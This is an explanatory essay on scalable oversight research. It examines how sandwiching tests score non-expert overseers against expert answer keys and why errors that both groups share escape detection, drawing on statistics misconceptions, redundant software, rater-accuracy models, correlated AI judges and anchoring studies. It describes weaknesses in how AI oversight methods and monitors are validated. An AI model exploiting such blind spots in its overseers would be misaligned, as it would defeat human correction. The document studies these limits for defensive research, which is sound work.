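# Errors that novice and expert overseers share, and what they do to tests of AI oversight

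## What do expert-scored oversight tests measure, and what is a shared error?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. To test a supervision method, researchers usually have non-experts use it to supervise a capable model, then score the result against the judgement of experts. The score measures how close the non-experts came to the experts, so it doesn't capture mistakes that both groups make.

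Misreading a confidence interval is a good example of such a mistake. Suppose a researcher measures something in a sample of people and reports that the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The 95% describes the procedure. If the researcher repeated the study many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean. The true mean and the numbers 0.1 and 0.4 stay the same across the repeats, so the mean either lies between them or it doesn't. It's easy to misread the 95% as meaning that the true mean would land between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of the repeats.

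In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six statements about a confidence interval, including the one about repeats. All six were false by the paper's account. In a later summary, Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) wrote that the researchers accepted more than three of the six on average and did not clearly do better than students who had never had a lecture on statistics. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to critics, reports that the most common response among the 151 non-students in the data was to accept all six statements. The next most common was to accept only the one about repeats.

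The critics have a point about the total. In *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) argue that some of the six statements are defensible under another reading of a confidence interval, and that the questionnaire's design may have produced the result. Their replication added two correct statements to the list. Still, it is hard to see which reading would make the statement about repeats defensible.

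That statement could appear in an oversight test, where an AI system summarises the study for a first-year student and misinterprets the interval. The student must approve or reject the summary, and approves it. A psychology researcher who holds the same mistaken view then marks the student's decision correct. The oversight method gets a point even though the student approved a false statement.

Something close to this has happened. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and methodology instructors, and found misunderstandings in every group. The review excluded studies of laypeople, so students without statistics lectures are the closest to laypeople here. It also found that some surveys meant to catch people misreading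 statistics had a wrong option marked as correct. Textbooks may be one way such mistakes spread. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that defined or explained statistical significance got it wrong.

### Sandwiching

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of their output, and this stops working well when the judges cannot tell good output from bad. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who judge a model's code but cannot tell from reading it how it will run. The problem is hard to study because researchers need someone more knowledgeable than the judges to identify their mistakes, and no such person exists when a model outperforms everybody.

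Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She started from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had learned a lot about illness, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it would continue a prompt the way a random internet user might. A computer can learn Go without human judges because the rules determine who won. No such rules determine whether health advice is good, and Cotra calls tasks like this "fuzzy".

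She proposed picking a fuzzy task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that it is sandwiched between them. The less capable group then tries to train or steer the model, and succeeds if it reproduces the more capable group's judgements. In one of her examples, expert engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to match the result by some other process. Another example does the same with translation between English and French, using people who know only one of the two languages. She expected the weaker group to need help: models that explain technical terms, ways to split a problem among many people, and ways to separate the workers' good judgements from their mistakes.

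The weaker group acts as the overseers, whose judgement checks or trains the system. The stronger group, the experts, may not take part until the end. In the version that later experimenters adopted, the overseers also may not consult anything the experts have written, since future overseers of a superhuman model will have nobody to consult.

Cotra also considered what happens when a model outgrows every expert. Her working assumption was that techniques that had helped weaker groups match stronger ones across several domains and skill levels would probably keep working a little beyond the best humans. She knew of "no particular reason" to expect otherwise. She suggested some checks for that stage, such as giving AI assistance to both novices and experts and seeing whether they end up with similar models, or comparing a stock-picking model with one trained on which shares actually rose. The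 second check differs in kind from sandwiching because a share price does not depend on what the scoring experts believe.

### The first worked instance

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the idea into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They gave two sets of multiple-choice questions to their participants and to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and the participants lacked the knowledge to do well on it. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had only five minutes.

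The team hired ten people, five for each task, and had each of them answer 100 questions with the assistant's help and another 100 without. They then dropped one person from each group. These two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY with no help at all, against 57% and 49% for the others, and had beaten the model's best result. With them in the data there was no sandwich, though Bowman and colleagues concede that leaving them out creates a selection effect. The results for the rest, as a percentage of questions answered correctly, were these:

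| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Assistant alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted votes | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

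Bowman and colleagues found that a person using an unreliable assistant scored higher than either the person or the assistant alone, beating the assistant's best result by about ten points. This was encouraging for a first attempt that used only a chat window. They did not claim that the method would be enough for more capable systems.

No experts took part. The team replaced them with the answer key, the list of answers that the test treats as correct, and described the change as a relaxation of Cotra's design. The 90% in the bottom row for MMLU is the benchmark creators' guess at what a committee of experts would score. The percentages above it are measured accuracy, the share of answers that agree with the key. True accuracy, the share of answers that are in fact right, equals measured accuracy only if the key has no mistakes that matter, and MMLU's key has some.

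Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is earlier than a strict sandwiching test would allow. This was meant to let them find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But seeing the answers removed one of the hardest parts of real oversight, which is deciding without any answers whether a method is good enough to trust.

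This work is old by the field's standards, and current models answer exam questions of this kind far better than that assistant did, but the experimental design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without software expertise steers a model that writes a product requirements document, and an expert who took no part judges the result. Many experiments now use an AI model as the overseer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model rewards a stronger one's answers under three conditions: after a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers; after a consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong; or after seeing only the answer.

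### Random, systematic and shared error

Suppose five people use an accurate tape to measure a table that is exactly 100 cm long, and they get 99.6, 99.8, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.3 cm. Every reading is slightly wrong, but the average is 100.0 cm. This is random error, or noise, and it tends to cancel out as more readings are averaged.

Now somebody cuts the first centimetre off the tape and nobody notices. The same five people read 100.6, 100.8, 101.1, 101.2 and 101.3, with an average of 101.0, and five hundred more people with that tape would only make everyone surer of 101.0. This is systematic error, or bias. If L is the true length, b the bias and eᵢ the random slip of person i, each reading is

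xᵢ = L + b + eᵢ

and the average of n readings is L + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. When the slips are independent and lean neither way, the last term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bias b doesn't shrink at all.

A shared error is a systematic error made by both the overseers and the experts who score them, so whether an error is shared depends on who does the checking. An inspector with a steel rule gets 100.0 and catches the five's systematic error of one centimetre. An inspector whose tape came off the same damaged roll gets 101.0 and passes their measurement, so the error is shared. Both sides have to be wrong in the same way. An inspector with a stretched tape that reads 99.0 is also a centimetre out, but would fail the five.

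Bowman and colleagues' experiment shows signs of both noise and bias. Pooling the votes of four unassisted people raised their MMLU score from 57% to 66%, as expected if many of their mistakes were random. When participants used the assistant, the pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 questions but matched the answer key on only 81% of them. That leaves about 16 questions on which the group was nearly certain and its answer differed from the key. All four had consulted the same assistant, and the team sometimes saw participants accept its false claims when these sounded confident and plausible. Unless the key was wrong, these look like systematic errors that were not also in the key, which is why scoring against it reveals them.

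*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, treats the human judge as a source of answers that a procedure can query repeatedly. Enough queries will overcome random noise in the answers, but to get around a systematic error the procedure has to ask different questions that the judge gets right. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. A commenter asked how anyone could verify that fraction by experiment when many of the questions have no known true answers. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers. That helps with errors that expertise and time remove, but a shared error is one that remains after the experts' training.

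### Facts, methods and values

On questions of fact, such as how long a table is or whether a program crashes, an error is an answer that doesn't match the world, even if every expert in the field gives it.

Judgements of research method fit the definition less neatly. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of proposals for machine-learning studies that differed by one planted flaw. The judges missed many of the flaws and favoured conventional practice even when it was the flawed choice. This is no direct evidence about human reviewers, but novices and professors could easily share a preference for convention. According to the paper, some design choices can't be settled from the proposals alone, and finding the better one may require running both and comparing the results. An error of method is then a judgement that such a comparison would overturn, so a right answer exists, but the people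 who write the answer key may not know it.

The problem is worse for questions that no comparison can settle, such as how much one clean safety test should lower a person's estimate that a model is dangerous. Competent experts might well answer that question differently. The answer key would then record its writer's opinion, and an overseer who disagreed would lose a point without having made a demonstrable mistake. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they say that alignment research involves many such tasks.

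It is not obvious that experts exist on questions of value. A panel of ethicists and a panel of the public could disagree about whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die, even if nobody had misunderstood anything. A sandwiching test would still count the disagreement as the public's failure to reach expert level. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues sensibly list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

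Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on human oversight at Google DeepMind, hold that humans are "definitionally" the source of information about human values. They explained to a commenter that people can misreport their values when they are hurried or badly informed, or fail to see what those values imply. But if no human would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions, then the action is not in line with human values, and no further fact could change that. The commenter replied that people aren't consistent enough for this, because their answers shift with the framing of an argument and with what they have read, and they sometimes reject their own earlier answers when asked about them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the related argument that human preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard, because misinformation or oppressive conditions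 may have shaped them.

Both sides can accept a modest sense of "error": a value judgement is mistaken if the people who make it would take it back on reflection, with accurate information and time to think. Novices and experts can share errors in this sense. Suppose novices and ethicists both prefer a treatment when they hear that it saves 90 patients in 100, and both reject it when they hear that 10 in 100 die. A test that used only the first wording would show perfect agreement, but most people in either group would probably want to revise their answer if they saw the two wordings side by side.

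This sense of error does not apply when careful reflection leads people to different conclusions. A test can still show whose judgement the overseers matched, but it would be a mistake to call the mismatches errors. This sense also does not cover cases where everyone endorses something wrong even after all the reflection one could ask for. Bridgers and colleagues hold that such cases cannot arise, at least when the question is what human values are. Someone who thinks moral truth is independent of human opinion will say they can, but would have to admit that no panel of human scorers could ever detect them.

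## Why does the test score not reveal an error that the experts share?

Papers on AI oversight often call agreement with an answer key "accuracy". For example, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) benchmarks small language models as judges and defines a judge's accuracy as its agreement with a program that checks each answer against the benchmark's key. This is measured accuracy, and there is an exact formula for the gap between it and true accuracy.

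Take any question with one right answer. If the key is right, an answer matches the key exactly when it is right, so the question adds the same amount to both kinds of accuracy. If the key is wrong, an answer can match the key or be right, but it can't do both. A match then adds only to measured accuracy, and a right answer adds only to true accuracy. Over the whole test, this gives

measured accuracy − true accuracy = P(answer matches a wrong key) − P(answer is right where the key is wrong)

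Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and the key is wrong on 60 of them. Two groups of overseers answer the questions, each using a different oversight method:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 940 sound keys | 850 | 860 |
| Matches with the 60 wrong keys | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers on those 60 questions | 5 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| True accuracy | 85.5% | 91.0% |

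The score of method A is 4.5 points too high, which is (50 − 5)/1,000, and the score of method B is 4 points too low. Method A scores 3 points higher than method B on the test, although its true accuracy is 5.5 points lower. Perhaps the people using method A learned from the same textbooks as the experts who wrote the key. Method B helps people avoid the textbook mistake, and they lose a mark each time they do. An overseer who answered every question correctly would score 94.0% on this test, while one who always gave the experts' answers would score 100%.

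The researchers who run the test can't see the middle rows of the table. For method A they see 900 matches and 100 mismatches. They might reread the mismatches to check the key, but only 10 of the 60 wrong keys are there. The other 50 are among the matches, which nobody has a reason to reread. Rereading would uncover more wrong keys with method B, whose 130 mismatches include 50 right answers, but an expert who shares the key author's misconception will confirm the key.

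Wrong keys do less harm when they come from random slips, such as typing errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, 60 of the keys are mistyped, and a group of overseers is right 90% of the time whether or not the key is wrong. On the 60 questions with a bad key, they choose the right answer 54 times and the mistyped option about twice. They score 84.8% on the whole test, about five points below their true accuracy. In a master's thesis, Torrance (1994) makes the same point about medicine, that comparing junior clinicians with a fallible senior one will generally overstate the juniors' errors. That holds if the juniors and the senior make their mistakes independently. If the senior taught the juniors the mistake, the comparison can understate their errors.

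Random slips in the key also do not change the expected ranking of methods. If T is true accuracy and w is the share of questions with a wrong key, the expected score on four-option questions is (1 − w)T + w(1 − T)/3, which rises with T. When w is 6%, the slips shrink the differences between methods by about 8%. Errors that the experts share can reverse the ranking, as they did for methods A and B.

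### Why more experts do not help

Researchers often check an answer key by having several experts answer the same questions and reporting how often they agree. Agreement is a reasonable measure of noise, since experts who make random mistakes will mostly make them on different questions, but it is a poor measure of bias. When two experts disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. So if two experts disagree on 20% of such questions, their average error rate is at least 10% and could be as high as 90%.

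In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark for AI judges, in which a grader picks the better of two chatbot answers or calls a tie. The benchmark's creators called ten ties and the model GPT-4 called three. Using only such totals, without knowing any right answers, Corrada-Emmanuel shows that no possible answer key could put both graders above 46% correct on every kind of verdict. But the alarm depends on disagreement, and logical consistency "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect".

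Engineers ran into the same problem with software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when this hope is justified. Their mathematics applies directly here if "program" is replaced by "expert" and "input" by "question".

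Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen expert errs on question x. If two experts are chosen independently, the probability that both err on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the questions gives

P(both err) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average error rate and Var(θ) measures how much the error rate varies from question to question. If the experts' errors were independent, the probability would be E[θ]² alone. Eckhardt and Lee prove that this happens only if θ is the same for every question, apart from questions that never come up. Choosing the experts independently isn't enough, because some questions are harder than others and the hard ones trip up both experts. Their illustration uses two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time,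 against 25% for independent coins.

Misconceptions can make the excess of shared errors far larger than one point in a hundred. Suppose that on a test of yes-or-no questions, every expert gets the same 90% of the questions right, and 60% of experts miss each remaining question. A random expert then errs on 6% of the test. If experts' errors were independent, two random experts would both err on 0.36% of the test, but they both err on 3.6%, ten times as often. When one expert is wrong, a second is also wrong 60% of the time.

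Larger panels err more often in this case. The majority of five experts errs on 6.8% of the questions, the majority of 25 errs on about 8.5%, and larger panels approach 10%. Eckhardt and Lee show that as a group grows, its failure rate approaches the share of questions on which more than half of the population errs, plus half the share on which exactly half does. They thought a case like this one "perhaps highly unlikely" in software, and proved that voting helps on average when no more than half of the population errs on any question. Even then, voting can help far less than it would if errors were independent. In one of their examples, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and using five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while independent errors would have allowed a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold.

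In an oversight test, the novice and the expert come from different populations. If a novice errs on question x with probability θₙ(x) and an expert with probability θₑ(x), both err with probability E[θₙ]E[θₑ] + Cov(θₙ, θₑ). The covariance is positive when the questions that fool novices also tend to fool experts, and a test that uses the expert's answers as its key then passes more wrong answers than it would if their errors were independent. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and found that diverse methods reduce the probability that the programs fail together. As the statistics textbooks showed, the novices and experts in a sandwiching experiment may not be very diverse in this sense.

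### Testing independence with real programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters accepted each version only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program, which served as the answer key.

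Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 126 of the million cases, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were misconceptions of the kind that matters for oversight. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is fine in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry,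 since the specification was clear on both. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, whose program shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs and did not make N-version programming useless. They also acknowledged that they could not have detected a fault shared by all 28 programs, including the gold program that served as their answer key. They considered such a fault very unlikely and pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion, which is true because they were trying to show that errors coincide. But when researchers are trying to show that an oversight method works, every undetected common fault makes their result look better than it is.

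Knight and Leveson's experiment has held up with AI programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers.

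Experts can agree more often than independent errors would predict because they share knowledge as well as errors. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to compare the same 200 pairs of materials using charts of their electron energies. They checked the choices against a numerical score that is higher for materials with flat energy bands, a feature linked to unusual superconductivity and magnetism. If the score were always right and two experts erred independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they would disagree with probability e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than that.

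Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts share a criterion the score misses, though anyone who treated the score as the answer key would see a shared error. They caution that the count of 44 doesn't establish this by itself, and rely on the size of the gap after allowing for how hard each comparison was. To an outsider, their better evidence is that the learned preferences pick out real compounds with partly flat bands that the score would have thrown away. The pattern of agreement would look the same if all ten experts had learned the same false rule, so only examining the materials themselves can tell the difference.

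### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A well-known method estimates how accurate people are when nobody has the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. The manual for the statistics software Stan describes the same model in terms of raters, items and categories.

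The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each rater's error rates. It can start from the majority's answer to each question. It temporarily treats those answers as true and calculates how often each rater gives each possible response for each true answer, such as "yes" when the answer is "no". It then uses these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates under which the observed ratings are most probable.

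Agreement can reveal accuracy, despite what Corrada-Emmanuel showed, if we add the assumption that the raters' errors on a question are independent of each other once its true answer is fixed. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and rater i is right with probability aᵢ on all of them. Write gᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, which is zero for a rater who guesses and one for a perfect rater. Under independence, raters i and j agree with probability (1 + gᵢgⱼ)/2. Three raters give three agreement rates, which is enough to solve for the three unknowns. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then g₁g₂ = 0.48, g₁g₃ = 0.32 and g₂g₃ = 0.24. So g₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. Raters 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

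On questions with two possible answers, raters who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. To choose between these two solutions, a researcher has to assume that the raters do better than chance, and can't check that assumption from the ratings.

Shared errors do more damage than independent ones because they break the independence assumption without showing up in how often the experts agree. Suppose three experts answer a set of two-choice questions, and all three hold a misconception that affects 20% of the questions. Each expert gives the right answer 90% of the time on the unaffected questions and the misconception's answer 90% of the time on the affected ones, with slips that are independent between experts. Each expert's true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. But any two of them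 agree 82% of the time on both kinds of question, just as two independent raters with 90% accuracy would, so the method estimates their accuracy at 90%.

Suppose a fourth expert doesn't hold the misconception and is right 90% of the time on affected and unaffected questions alike. This expert often disagrees with the other three on the affected questions, so the method estimates the expert's accuracy at 74%. It has swapped the best rater's accuracy with that of the other three. Collecting more questions would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Checking how well the model fits wouldn't help either, because the ratings look like independent errors around one answer per question, even though that answer is false on a fifth of the questions.

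Skene later applied this kind of estimate to surgery. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams and colleagues had ten anaesthetists judge from the data of 200 patients whether each was fit for an operation. They then estimated each patient's "true" category. Their abstract rightly puts "true" in quotation marks, because if all ten anaesthetists had underrated the danger of some condition, the estimate of that danger would have been too low as well.

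According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), later models for crowdsourced labels added factors such as the raters' expertise and each item's difficulty, but typically still treated the votes as independent given those factors. The paper instead models the dependence between AI judges, which may share prompts or ways of failing.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this dependence among ten AI judges choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. They use the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, to estimate how many independent judges would provide the same information. Ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than about five.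 Better judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Hossain and colleagues counted a vote as an error when it differed from a trusted label, so a mistake that the judges share with whoever wrote the labels doesn't count as an error. They tested how sensitive the results were to bad labels by flipping between 1% and 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely changed. That is reassuring about random noise in the labels, but the test doesn't cover labels that are wrong in the same direction as the judges.

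### What the score can bound

If overseers match the answer key on 90% of the questions, that score alone is consistent with any true accuracy from 0% to 100%. Their accuracy is 0% if the key is wrong on every question where they matched it and they were also wrong on the rest. It is 100% if the key is right on every question where they matched it and wrong on the other 10%, where they were right. An accuracy of 0% is implausible for a medical exam, but we know this from evidence outside the score, such as the fact that doctors who follow the textbook cure people.

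The score gives a range for true accuracy once the researcher can put an upper limit on the share of wrong keys. If at most a share w of the keys is wrong, true accuracy lies within w of measured accuracy. In the example with 1,000 questions, w is 6%, so a score of 90% means a true accuracy between 84% and 96%. To be sure that one method is better than another on the same questions, the gap between their scores has to be more than 2w, which is 12 points here, and Method A leads by only 3.

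The value of w is hard to find. A second panel of experts can re-mark the key and find slips and some real mistakes, but not the mistakes it shares with the first panel. If its corrections are right, their number gives a lower limit on w, but the bound needs an upper limit. An upper limit requires evidence that doesn't depend on what the experts believe, such as a measurement or the result of running the program.

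## Which misconceptions and biases survive expert training?

Psychologists don't need an answer key to detect some of the errors that experts share. They split a group at random and give both halves the same problem, except for one detail that should make no difference, such as the order of two questions or a number that came from a roll of the dice. If the halves give different answers on average, the detail has biased at least one of them, whatever the right answer is. Running the experiment on both experts and laypeople shows whether training reduces the bias.

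For other errors, researchers ask questions that science has settled and check whether trained people still lean towards the naive answer. Both kinds of study have found some errors that training barely reduces and others that it removes. Whether training removes an error seems to depend on how quickly and clearly experts find out when they are wrong.

### Intuitions that scientists hold back

Teleological explanations, such as "rain falls so that plants can grow", explain an event by a purpose it serves. Children like them, and physical scientists explicitly reject them for natural phenomena. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston suspected that the scientists were still inclined to accept them. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), they asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations true or false, some under time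 pressure and some without a time limit. The scientists under time pressure accepted more unwarranted teleological explanations, although they still did well on control questions.

The team then tested academics in the humanities, who also accepted more of these explanations under time pressure. According to a digest in The Psychologist, they accepted fewer than college students did and no more than the physical scientists. So a long education of any kind seems to help, and a career in physics or chemistry doesn't add much.

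Time pressure matters for oversight tests. An expert who has time to score answers carefully can override a mistaken intuition and catch a hurried student's error. The two would share the error mainly if the expert was also rushing, which could easily happen when one person has to grade several hundred AI answers in an afternoon.

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, studied what happens to people's naive theories across the sciences after they learn scientific ones. According to Scientific American, they tested 150 college students on 200 statements, half of which fit naive intuition and half of which conflicted with it. Students were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, note that people find "bubbles have weight" harder to verify than "bricks have weight".

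These intuitions persist for decades. Shtulman and Harrington asked 104 adults with an average age of about 20 and 48 with an average age of 65 to verify statements from ten domains. Some statements fit intuition, such as that the moon revolves around the Earth, and others didn't, such as that the Earth revolves around the sun. The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, but they still took longer to verify the counterintuitive statements, more than four decades after learning the science. Professional scientists also showed this delay.

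*How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, a post on the Cognition and Culture site, describes an experiment that found a similar effect in expert physicists' memory. The physicists watched an object move, freeze and vanish, then had to recall where it had been. They tended to remember it further along a path that fits impetus physics, the pre-Newtonian idea that a thrown object carries its own supply of force.

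This is weaker evidence of shared error than it seems, because a correct answer is still correct when it comes slowly. The physicists misremembered the moving dot, but scoring a calculation doesn't rely on that kind of memory. The old theory probably matters most when an expert answers quickly and has no reason to check.

### Anchoring among estate agents

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Plous describes the best-known demonstration in his textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it showed. People who had seen 65 then gave a median estimate of 45%, and those who had seen 10 gave 25%.

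Few people know or care much about that percentage, so Northcraft and Neale (1987) tried the effect on professionals doing their own job. They had dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house for twenty minutes with a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use. The packets were identical except for the listing price. An official appraisal, which the agents did not see, had put one of the houses at $135,000. For that house, Plous gives these averages:

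| Listing price in the packet | Agents' estimate of appraised value | Lowest offer they would accept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

The anchoring index measures this effect as the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if they adopt it completely. Here the listing price rose by $30,000 and the average appraisal by $14,550, so the index is about 49%. But most of the rise in appraisals came at the bottom of the range, and the average changed by only about $2,000 between listing prices of $129,900 and $149,900.

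For the experiment as a whole, Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives an anchoring index of 41% for the agents and 48% for business students, according to A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012). Experience reduced the effect by about a seventh. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents were less aware of its effect, and only about one in ten named the price among their top three considerations.

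A newer experiment, reported in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found larger anchoring effects for both groups and a similar gap between them. The anchoring index was 67% for professional agents and 86% for undergraduates.

This may not be a bias. A seller may know things about a house that a visitor can't see in twenty minutes, so an agent has some reason to raise an estimate when the asking price is high. But the agents did not describe their reasoning this way, and it would be odd for them to leave out evidence they had knowingly relied on. A cleaner test needs a number that carries no information.

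### Anchoring in criminal sentences

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews several experiments in which legal professionals read a realistic case file and chose a sentence. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience sentenced a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The experimenters first showed them a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation and told them the number was random. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

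Some participants might not have believed the experimenters, so in the next experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), junior lawyers rolled the dice themselves and wrote the result down as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, the lawyers who rolled nine still gave longer sentences.

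Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an earlier experiment in which trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average read a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. The difference in sentences was about 36% of the difference in demands, a ratio called the anchoring index.

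Most of these experiments compared experienced judges with junior lawyers rather than laypeople, so they show what experience adds to legal training. According to Englich, the two groups were equally biased, but the judges felt much more certain of their sentences. This is a problem for oversight methods that rely on confidence. Bowman and colleagues weighted their participants' votes by confidence, and UK AISI's research agenda on cognitive science includes the question of whether weighting human ratings this way could improve AI training. Such weighting would help if confident raters were more often right, but in a mixed panel of judges and junior lawyers it would favour the judges without reducing the bias.

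Later reviews support anchoring in general more than they support the dice result. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in studies with a control group and 0.91 in the others. They found signs that researchers may have left weak results unpublished, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance change the size of the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 effect sizes from all fields, puts the average difference between answers given after high and low anchors at 0.83 standard deviations, but also found extensive publication bias. It found weaker or no effects for random numbers, so the dice experiment seems less typical than its fame suggests.

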